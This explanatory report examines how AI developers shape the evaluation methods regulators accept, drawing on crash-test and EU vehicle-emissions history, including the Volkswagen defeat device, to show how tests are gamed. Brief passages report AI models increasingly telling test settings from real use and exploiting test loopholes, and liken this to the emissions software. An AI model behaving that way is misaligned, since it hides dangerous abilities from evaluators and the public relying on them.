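# Developer influence over which methods regulators accept as evidence of AI safety

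## What regulators accept as evidence of safety, and why developers have a say

A safety regulator is a public body that can keep a dangerous product off the market or order its withdrawal. Its staff cannot ride in every car or follow every patient who takes a drug, so they decide from evidence produced beforehand, such as test-track measurements, trial results, computer simulations or, sometimes, a written argument. An evidence standard is the rule or practice that determines which methods count as proof of safety and what result is good enough. Some evidence standards are laws that specify details such as the speed of the test vehicle, while others are little more than what an agency's staff have come to expect.

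The developer (called the manufacturer in older industries and the sponsor in medicine) is the company that builds the product and answers to the regulator for it. It has an interest in the content of that standard because it has to pass the test. Its own engineers have often helped to propose the test, design it or show that it works. This arrangement is old, but in artificial intelligence it is newer and more contentious, because the companies that make and sell AI models are also among the main designers and promoters of the tests for them, as *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out.

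### The five decisions in an evidence standard

In a crash test, technicians belt instrumented dummies into a new car, run it into a barrier at a set speed, and measure the forces on the dummies' heads and chests. Whether the car passes depends partly on five decisions, and different people may make each of them.

A regulator accepts a method when it decides that the method's results may support a safety claim. The evidence needed depends on what the developer must show. Crash tests with a barrier and dummies can support the claim that belted adults will survive a head-on collision at a given speed. The claim that the car is safe is much broader, since it also covers pedestrians, small children and the brakes. Acceptance is therefore best tied to a context of use, meaning the specific question, product and decision that the regulator had in mind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)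 makes this link in its guidance on AI, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026).

Someone must then choose the method. A crash test can use a rigid wall or one that crumples, a square hit or a glancing one, and a dummy the size of an average man or of a small woman. Each choice suits some cars better than others. Engineers who know where the barrier will strike can strengthen that part of the car and leave the rest alone.

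The passing result consists of a limit and a tolerance, which is how far a result can miss the limit and still pass. If the limit on a chest reading is 100 units and the tolerance is 10 percent, a car that measures 108 passes. Tolerances are reasonable because sensors drift and no two cars off the line are identical. But a reader who sees a limit of 100 in the regulations is unlikely to guess that a car can measure 110 and pass.

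The carmaker's own laboratory, a commercial laboratory that the carmaker pays, or the government may run the crash test. All three can use the same barrier and dummies, but they differ in who picks the car, who decides that a bad result came from a faulty run and repeats the test, and who sees the results that never go into the file.

The last decision concerns in-service monitoring, the collection of data on a product after release to check what the approval tests showed. For cars, accident records make it possible to discover that people keep dying in a model that did well against the barrier, which would mean that the claim was too narrow or the method did not reproduce real collisions well. A lax choice in any one of these decisions can undo strict choices in the others. For example, even the strictest limit does not protect people if the carmaker may submit a specially reinforced car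 for testing.

The nearest equivalent of a crash test for AI models is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations score the model on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark is a set of tasks that many developers share so that they can compare models. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and remark that practising law is different from passing the exam. The headlines implied that GPT-4 could practise law, but the result showed only that it could pass the exam.

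*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes the harsher criticism that regulatory proposals treat safety benchmarks as crash tests, even though a model's score does not indicate how it will behave once people are using it. That claim is sweeping, but part of it has since gained support. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

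Developers also offer regulators safety cases and safety frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as evaluation results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests its models for severe risks and decides what to do about them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, most of which were not legally required to. A company that writes its own framework makes most of the five decisions itself, at least in the first draft.

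### What developers have and regulators lack

Before release, the developer is usually the only party that has the product. It also has the data on failures during development, earlier tests, and how much results vary from run to run, without which nobody can set a sensible tolerance. It employs many of the specialists, too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes AI regulators as relying heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce.

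Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that public regulators work much more slowly than AI progresses and have limited funds for inventing new ways to regulate it. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, so this account of governments' limits came partly from a developer, though it is not obviously wrong for that reason. Dickinson (2026), a legal scholar who generally distrusts technology-specific rules, reaches a similar view on different grounds in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed rules require, and that rules that come too early may lock in early designs.

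A regulator that shut developers out would therefore risk accepting a test that no laboratory can carry out reliably, or one that suited the last generation of products but gives little information about the present one. AI benchmarks become outdated in this way. They saturate when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum, and the scores then no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Waiting until the agency has built up its own expertise also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

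Developers can gain a say in evaluation methods without asking for it, because when the law doesn't specify a method, the people who already run tests supply one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* compares the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the FDA's guidance. It finds that in all three, regulators treat evaluation as indispensable and explain why they want it, but leave the technical detail to industry practice.

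### Regulatory capture and information capture

People were suspicious of this closeness long before AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it grew older. Writers on regulation have quoted the letter ever since as proof that industries take over their regulators, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) points out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

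In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products, and fix prices. Each of these costs the public more than the industry gains. The public puts up with it because informing oneself and voting on every such question would take each citizen far too much time and effort.

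One of Stigler's examples resembles evidence standards because it concerns a technical limit. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Damage to roads cannot explain that difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers had many trucks and where railway hauls were so long that trucks posed little threat to the railways. But limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were simply protecting the roads.

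Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. Even admirers think the article goes too far, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture more carefully, as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, a company's gain from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Whoever alleges capture has to give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

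Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. Under weak capture, a crash test that a carmaker has skewed somewhat in its own favour may still keep the most dangerous cars off the road.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes a different mechanism, information capture, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She defines it as the use of excessive information, and of the time and expense needed to deal with it, to gain control over regulatory decisions. US law requires an agency to consider all the comments it receives on a proposed rule but doesn't limit how much anyone may send, whereas appeal courts cap the length of briefs. Companies with technical and legal staff therefore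 have a strong incentive to send more. As the file grows, groups that speak for the public run out of time, money or expertise and drop out, leaving the agency with one well-informed party that can also credibly threaten to sue.

Information capture does not require anyone to be corrupt. Older theories of capture depend on officials whom an industry can win over, say with the promise of a later job, whereas information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it. According to Wagner, it can also happen when the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anything. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so some information capture would not be regulatory capture by their definition, although the public might lose just as much. Wei, Ezell and colleagues take a broader view in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They ask whether industry influence produced a policy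 against the public interest, and they treat shaping what policymakers know as one channel among several.

Ordinary expert advice can look much like undue influence from outside. Suppose a carmaker's engineer tells the agency that a sensor in the dummy's neck reads low in cold weather. Her employer may well benefit from the correction, but it is still advice, because it is true, it helps the agency do what it was trying to do, and a rival or a safety group could check it in an afternoon. If the company instead submitted four thousand pages on the sensor that only its own staff could follow, the agency would have to rely on the company to interpret them, even if every page were accurate. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, and reserve the word "capture" for influence that unjustly puts private interests above public ones. A large industry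 presence also doesn't always bring a large amount of evidence. Tran and colleagues found that businesses commenting on US AI proposals cited fewer sources than universities or civil society groups did in comments of equal length.

### How large a role?

The argument for giving developers a large role is that they know how their product fails, and a test designed without that knowledge may miss the failures that matter. The argument is stronger in AI because the testing methods are immature. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy" compared with that for cars and aircraft, and that it was hard to discover everything a system might do wrong without releasing it widely. He asked for public funding of measurement so that later standards would be meaningful. Where methods do not exist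 yet, few people outside the companies are in a position to try to invent them.

Abdu and Jacobs read the same testimony as a case for delay that also places industry expertise at the centre of any eventual rules. They object that designing an evaluation involves policy choices that appear technical: whose safety counts, and which harms and abilities matter. In other industries, they argue, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard through a recognised procedure, and products are then tested against it. AI companies release the tests first and use them in place of an agreed standard. Since nobody has settled which evaluation suits which purpose, a developer can also choose the one that makes its model look best.

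A developer can get a misleadingly good score by testing many models and reporting only the best result, even if every measurement is honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the case of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. If a poor model has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 27 such models passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 percent, assuming their results are independent. On a leaderboard, the worst result is usually an undeserved reputation, but the stakes are higher once a regulator relies on such scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system could then win approval on a strategically designed set of tests while its real abilities and risks differed from what the score implied.

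Some critics conclude that the state should stop writing rules of this kind. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. Carpenter and Moss think many writers reach this conclusion too quickly, because weakly captured regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation. Abdu and Jacobs would also keep evaluations, but they want standards to be agreed before the tests are written, with the public interest represented in drafting both.

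Much of the disagreement shrinks once it is clear which of the five decisions a developer is influencing. The developer's knowledge bears most directly on the method. It is far less relevant to the claim and the passing result, because engineering knowledge cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. These decisions cannot be fully separated, since a choice of method can narrow the claim without anyone saying so, and setting a tolerance depends on measurements that only the developer may have. A regulator can accept a company's figure for how much the readings vary and still set the limit itself, but it has to trust that figure unless someone outside the company can repeat the runs.

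## How to find out who shaped an accepted method

Tracing a developer's influence over a test mostly means comparing documents. It works best on one requirement at a time, because a whole law has too many authors. Fan and Yao (2026) observe in *Who Gets Heeded?* that people who comment on US rules usually fight over a particular obligation, such as a threshold, an exemption, a deadline or a duty to monitor. The tolerance on a crash-test reading is an obligation of similar scope. Suppose an agency's first draft let a car exceed the chest limit by 5 percent, the final rule allows 10 percent, and someone wants to know why.

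### Following one number through the drafts

The first step is to collect every version of the text and put them in date order, which shows roughly when the number changed. Some drafts are easy to find. California's legislature publishes each amended version of a bill, so anyone can compare the successive texts of SB 813, a bill on independent auditors for AI. Drafts that circulate inside an agency or a standards committee are harder to get, and even formal submissions can be missing from the public files. For their study of public comments on AI proposals, Tran and colleagues had to file a freedom-of-information request to get 146 of the comments.

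The next step is to find out who was in touch with the agency between the two drafts. Written submissions, meeting registers and committee membership lists (with each member's employer) all help, but meeting registers seldom record more than names and dates. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023. That figure doesn't show whether anyone at those meetings discussed how to test a model.

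The next step is to compare each request with the final rule. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the request is specific, because a request for "more flexibility" would match almost any loosening of a rule, while a request for exactly 10 percent, with the rounding method that later appears in the final text, would match very little else. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in US rulemaking, makes this comparison on a larger scale. It identifies coalitions of commenters and, for a random sample of rules, codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted.

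The comparison should also include refused requests. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe Google's response to an early draft of the European Union's AI Act. Google asked the EU to clarify that open-source software was out of scope, and the final Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under certain other articles. Google also wanted the Act to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, some of which let a company train a model without collecting the data in one place. It argued that a company using them could not meet the draft's requirements on datasets. The final Act has no explicit exemption for these technologies. Reporting only the first request would make Google look more successful than it was.

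The last thing to collect is a list of who gained. In the crash-test example, that means finding the cars that pass at 10 percent but fail at 5. When governments vote on a number, as EU members did on how far diesel cars could exceed an emissions limit on the road, it also helps to know what each government wanted before the vote and which companies build cars in its country.

### Why a match is not proof of capture

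Suppose the search shows that the carmaker asked for 10 percent in March, the draft changed in May, and the company's best-selling model measures 108 against a limit of 100. That would not be enough to establish capture, though according to Daniel Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, much of the research on capture has stopped at this kind of evidence. Several generations of scholars found a correlation between agency decisions and the regulated industry's wishes, but few could show that capture caused it. Carpenter lists other possible explanations: the agency may simply have represented an affected group, it may have had sensible reasons to give weight to other features of the firms, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

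All of these could apply to the tolerance. Independent laboratories may have found that readings from identical cars differ by 8 percent from run to run, which would make the carmaker's request technically sound. The agency may adjust its rules for anyone who writes in with a practical problem, including safety groups. Or it may have feared that a strict tolerance would put a small manufacturer with only one model out of business. People can dispute that judgement without supposing that the large carmaker influenced it.

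Records can help distinguish these explanations. If the agency changed the tolerance because readings were noisy, the laboratory data should predate the change, and the new tolerance should be about as wide as the noise. If the agency treats everyone alike, safety groups that brought evidence of similar quality should have succeeded about as often as carmakers. An internal draft from February that already contained the 10 percent figure would rule out the March letter as the cause, but not an earlier phone call.

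Carpenter and Moss compare a hasty finding of capture to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father a few days before the father's death. The quarrel justifies investigating the son but not convicting him. One of their examples is the US limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the limits once they complied, and he presumed this was because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the general difficulty of changing any US rule, or broad public support could also have kept the limits in place. Viscusi had usefully identified who gained, but he had not shown that the limits survived because of those firms.

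The agency and the company hold most of the records that could meet Carpenter's standard, so secrecy makes capture harder to prove, whether or not it occurred. An essay in ProMarket suggests that a well-accepted index of capture might help, but concedes a lack of suitable metrics and of qualified people to apply them without bias. In the meantime, it makes sense to distinguish influence from capture. A developer influenced a method if the method would have been different without the developer. Capture requires more, including harm to the public and, on Carpenter and Moss's definition, intent. For someone deciding how far to trust a test, evidence of influence is often enough, because it justifies having somebody else check the test.

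### Comments and final rules

Public comments are among the best-preserved parts of the record. US agencies generally have to invite them before issuing a final rule, so researchers can look for influence across many rules at once, though their results don't agree very well. Studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which Tran and colleagues review, found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final rules. *When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Mass letter campaigns seem to achieve little. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 campaigns that sent identical or nearly identical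 letters to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and found that the agency responded to a limited extent in its procedures but not in the substance of its rules.

Fan and Yao come closest to tracing one requirement at a time. From 6,145 EPA dockets (the official files on proposals) from 2010 to 2022, they selected 36 rulemakings with 70,075 comments and followed the individual obligations in them. Rulemakings that attracted more engagement were also revised more. But within a single rulemaking, neither the amount of engagement with an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how that obligation changed. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

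This is evidence against the view that comments drive the details of rules. It does not rule out industry influence, because a revision that nobody requested in a comment could come from the agency reconsidering its own draft, from reviewers elsewhere in government, or from a conversation that was never recorded in the docket. An agency's published replies don't help much in distinguishing these sources. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court.

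Tran and colleagues study an earlier stage, the supply of evidence to officials. Their sample is 40 proposals and requests for information on AI from ten US federal agencies, and the 2,664 comments left after they removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and sorted the commenters by type of organisation. Finally, they estimated how often each type of organisation cited each kind of source in comments of equal length.

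University commenters cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, and government sources more than twice as often. Firms may therefore be leaving the formal argument to their associations. Self-citation was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. About 42 percent of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been through peer review when the comment arrived.

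Information capture through public comments should produce a large volume of technical material from companies. Tran and colleagues did not find this, but their method could have missed some of it. They excluded appended reports and other supplementary files, where a very long technical submission would probably be. Their "website" category can include technical reports on a company's own site, so a developer's detailed account of its evaluations might count as an informal source. The study also could not measure whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the proposals have not led to any regulation.

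### Influence before anyone drafts a rule

Comments come late, when an agency already has a proposal. To learn about earlier and less formal influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most in US AI policy.

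Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and "information management", mostly withholding important facts about models, in 9. The status of technical experts and executives came up in 7, as did influence through the media. Only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information, which fits what Tran and colleagues later found in the comments.

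The examples most relevant to evidence standards fall under agenda-setting. According to two people Wei and colleagues interviewed, companies can promote their own practices as the default standard. One expert thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, in effect set the agenda for regulation. Companies can also choose the metrics for safety or fairness. The only interviewee cited on this, an AI ethics researcher, complained that firms treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, when it covers almost none of the problems AI is creating. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military with statistics that only the military can produce.

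The counts measure the number of interviews in which experts raised a channel as important. They don't measure how often the channel worked, and the table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not believe that US AI policy was already captured.

Yew and Judge explain more fully how a testing method can affect regulation before anyone drafts a rule. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to escape existing law and trying to change the law, mainly by lobbying. They argue that AI evaluations can help companies change the law. In their account, companies describe evaluations as rigorous, which makes a voluntary promise to act on the results look sufficient. Companies also describe the science of evaluation as immature, which makes binding rules look premature and more research look like the right priority. They then fund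 some of that research, and its results make evaluations and the voluntary promises based on them more credible.

Yew and Judge's evidence consists largely of what companies have written. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent" and encouraged it to help that science mature. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic also used the word "nascent" in a letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". A company can consistently use a test to trigger its internal precautions while considering it too unsettled to put into a statute. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. They explain how evaluations could steer oversight towards voluntary standards, and the documents show companies arguing for restraint, but neither the explanation nor the documents trace a particular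 regulator's decision about evaluations to those arguments.

### What news reports can establish

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of corporate capture, including lobbying, revolving doors between government and industry, and standard-setting by consortia or by a dominant company. They built the list from earlier research and weekly discussions among experts, then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The experts had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

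Two people read each article independently. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Discussion can correct mistakes, but another pair of readers might well arrive at a different total after discussion. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' collection and 3 percent of the Reuters sample.

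A good news report can establish that an official took a job with a company, or that a minister met its chief executive, and when. Someone tracing a method can then look up those names and dates in the official files. News coverage is a poor basis for estimating how common influence is, because reporters don't hear about every meeting and editors prefer some stories to others. It can also seldom show what a regulator would have done otherwise. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address correlations with, or effects on, regulatory outcomes, although they also write that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Some of the behavior they categorize, such as exaggerating what AI can do or disregarding existing law, may be serious misconduct even if it changed no rule.

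### Records of influence over a method

The history of a law can show that companies delayed it, narrowed it or won an exemption. But if the law requires only "appropriate testing", its history may not show who chose the test, because someone chooses it later, in guidance, in a technical annex, in a standards committee, or in an email telling a company which results to send.

The files worth asking for are more technical than those political reporters usually seek. They would include records of which methods the regulator considered, who proposed each one, and why it rejected the others. For a tolerance, they would include the repeated measurements behind the figure and the name of the laboratory that made them. For an AI evaluation, an important detail is whether the developer first ran its own models on the tasks before or after proposing them.

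Defaults need a different approach, because there may be no request to compare with the final wording. An investigator can instead check who first published the method, whether the regulator invited alternatives, and whether anyone outside the industry had one to offer. If a university group had published a workable rival test and the agency never looked at it, the agency is more likely to have deferred to the developer. If no rival existed, the agency may have had little choice.

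Good evidence of a developer's influence would be a file containing the regulator's written preference for another test, a dated proposal from the developer, a later draft that adopts the proposal, and a staff memo that relies on the developer's reasons. To show that this influence harmed the public, an outside laboratory would have to run both tests on the same products and find dangerous ones that passed the adopted test but failed the one the regulator gave up.

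## Setting a test procedure and its tolerances: vehicle emissions

Every new car model sold in the European Union has an official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure and must keep pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs, below a legal limit. Carmakers helped to shape the tests used to measure both, and people have argued over those tests for decades. Most of the carmakers' influence was lawful and concerned details that few outsiders noticed, but one company committed fraud.

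### How a laboratory drive becomes a legal figure

Until 2017 the EU tested cars on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A technician secured the car on rollers, and a driver followed a line of target speeds on a screen for just under 20 minutes. Equipment at the tailpipe collected the exhaust, and the laboratory divided the mass of each gas by the 11 kilometres driven. A car that produced 1,320 grams of CO2 therefore had an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre (g/km). Fixed conditions let laboratories reproduce each other's results and compare one car with another. But the cycle was gentle, with an average speed of about 34 km/h and only a few seconds at 120 km/h.

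In the laboratory, the car ran on rollers that had to resist its wheels as much as air and tarmac would. To measure this resistance, the carmaker's engineers drove the car to a high speed on a test track, put it in neutral and timed how quickly it slowed down. The less drag they recorded, the less fuel the car later burned in the laboratory. They could reduce the drag by choosing a smooth track, pumping the tyres hard and leaving off optional equipment. Before the laboratory test, they could charge the battery fully, so that the engine didn't have to, and heat the room to nearly 30°C. During the test, the driver could stay at the lower edge of the permitted band around each target speed. The industry called these options flexibilities, and most were legal, or at least nobody had prohibited them.

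One flexibility was a tolerance on the CO2 figure that the carmaker declared. The authority accepted the figure if the laboratory's measurement was no more than 4 percent higher, so a car that measured 124.8 g/km could be sold as a 120 g/km car. Measurements vary in both directions, but carmakers had good reason to use the tolerance only to declare lower figures. In many countries the buyer's tax depended on the declared figure, and from 2009 so did the companies' own EU targets.

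### Official and real CO2, year by year

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, began comparing official figures with drivers' fuel records in 2012. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), the largest of these comparisons, used 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The sources included fuel cards for company cars, tests by motoring magazines, and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their refuelling. The gap between real and official CO2 emissions is expressed as a share of the official figure.

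The yearly figures below also draw on the 2016 and 2017 editions of ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* and, for the test that replaced the NEDC, on ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024).

| Year of car | Official test | Gap, Spritmonitor drivers | Gap, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 7% | 8% |
| 2010 | NEDC | 21% | – |
| 2011 | NEDC | 24% | – |
| 2014 | NEDC | – | 40% |
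| 2015 | NEDC | – | 42% |
| 2016 | NEDC | – | 42% |
| 2017 | NEDC | 37% | 39% |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2022 | WLTP | 14% | – |

The apparent dip in 2017 comes from a change in the sample between editions. In the later sample, Tietge and colleagues found almost no change from 2016 to 2017.

Official emissions fell 30 percent, from 170 g/km in 2001 to 119 g/km in 2017, and by the official figures carmakers met their 2015 target two years early. Adding back the gap between official and real-world emissions gives roughly 184 and 165 g/km, a cut of only about 10 percent.

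Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, and climate foundations paid for the study. But an unusual group of drivers would make the gap too large or too small every year, which would not explain why it grew fivefold. A change in driving habits would also not easily explain why, in the 2014 edition, the gap jumped when a carmaker redesigned a model. A redesigned model goes through the official test again, which gives engineers a new chance to fit the car to the test.

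The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC between 2017 and 2020. It is longer and faster, and it gives manufacturers much less freedom in measuring drag and preparing the car. In a fact sheet, the ICCT (2016) forecast a gap of about 50 percent by 2020 without the new test and 30 percent with it. Early results were better than forecast, but the gap then began to grow again.

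### The Volkswagen case

In 2013 the ICCT commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT hoped to show Europeans that diesels could meet US limits on NOx, which were stricter than Europe's. The engineers used a portable emissions measurement system, a set of gas analysers small enough to travel in the car. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in a Californian government laboratory.

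California's regulator and the EPA asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but the cars still emitted too much when California tested them again. In September 2015, after the regulators had threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models, the company admitted that its engine software could detect an emissions test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Nobody steers a car being tested on rollers, and its speed follows a published pattern. When the signals matched the test, the software ran the exhaust treatment at full strength. Otherwise it switched to a setting that, by the EPA's account, raised NOx emissions to as much as 40 times the permitted level. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

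Software that does this is called a defeat device, and both US and EU law already prohibited it. In 2016 the company reached two multi-billion-dollar settlements with the EPA, according to European Sources Online.

European regulators had been warned. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, reported from road tests with portable instruments that diesel cars emitted two to four times their NOx limits. The European Parliament later set up a committee of inquiry, known as EMIS, to find out why nobody had acted. The Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) lists the large discrepancies between laboratory and road emissions first among the committee's conclusions. According to L24.lt's *MEPs urge EU Commission and member states to clean up their act*, the committee found that the Commission and the member states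 had known of the NOx discrepancy for more than a decade, but that national authorities had run only the standard approval tests and none had looked for defeat devices.

How much the Commission suspected is disputed. It told the inquiry that it had not known of any illegal behaviour, but S&D Group's *Dieselgate*, a statement by the Parliament's centre-left group, cites internal messages about "hard cycle beating" as a clear hint of possible defeat devices. The phrase could also describe lawful tuning of a car to a test, which everyone knew about. After years of seeing large gaps between test and road emissions that had legal causes, officials may have had little reason to think that another gap was a crime.

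Later measurements showed that other manufacturers' cars also had high emissions on the road. *Road Tested* pooled results from governments and independent laboratories for 541 diesel cars, and compared official and on-road NOx across 145 popular European models. Many of them emitted several times the limit on the road. Many manufacturers used software that reduced exhaust treatment in cool or hot weather, and argued that the law allowed this to protect the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Volkswagen setting which gave full treatment only between 15 and 33°C was a defeat device, and that a carmaker could not justify such a device if it operated for most of the year. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year. Companies and authorities had treated these prohibited settings as a technical exception for over a decade.

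### Who ran the approval tests, and who paid

Before a car model goes on sale in the EU, a national authority must approve it. Approval in one EU country is valid in all the others, so a carmaker can choose the authority it prefers. The authority usually relies on a technical service, a commercial testing company that the authority designates and the carmaker pays. The technical service's staff often watched the test in the carmaker's own laboratory, on a car the carmaker had picked.

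A testing company that displeases its customers may lose them to a competitor, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that this affects what auditors report. But this commercial pressure doesn't explain the Volkswagen fraud, because the cars also passed the same test cycle at the Californian government's laboratory. The test was so predictable that the cars' software could detect it. People worry that AI models could likewise detect tests and behave differently during them.

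Who pays for testing matters more for the flexibilities, because someone has to judge whether a track is too smooth or a repeated run is justified. In 2016 the Commission proposed breaking the financial link between carmakers and technical services. The law that has applied since September 2020 relies more on later checks. Each country must test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. National authorities must also verify official CO2 values by testing cars in service, according to EU Monitor. In its 2016 fact sheet, the ICCT had called for random checks by independent bodies and noted that US fuel economy rules already required them.

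### On-road tests and the conformity factor

The EU had been working since 2011 on a test that would be harder for a car's software to detect. In the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, a driver takes the car onto public roads with portable instruments attached, for 90 to 120 minutes split between town, country and motorway, so no two drives are the same. The rules still limit temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can emit more outside those limits. For this reason, the European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* asked for the test to cover a wide range of conditions.

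The limit for NOx from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km). The EU kept that limit and introduced a conformity factor, which is multiplied by the limit to give the highest on-road result allowed. A factor of 2.1 allows 2.1 × 80 = 168 mg/km.

Governments agreed on the factors in a committee vote on 28 October 2015, five weeks after the Volkswagen fraud became public. The carmakers' association ACEA had asked for about 2.75 at first and 1.7 later. The Commission's draft had been much stricter.

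| | Factor in the first years (NOx allowed) | Later factor (NOx allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | 1.6 (128 mg/km) | 1.2 (96 mg/km) |
| ACEA's request | 2.75 (220 mg/km) | 1.7 (136 mg/km) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168 mg/km) | 1.5 (120 mg/km) |

The adopted factors are close to halfway between the draft and the request, which suggests that they were set more by bargaining than by measurement. The Dutch government voted against them because it considered them too lenient, but most governments preferred them to the draft. In February 2016 a motion in the European Parliament to block them failed by 317 votes to 323.

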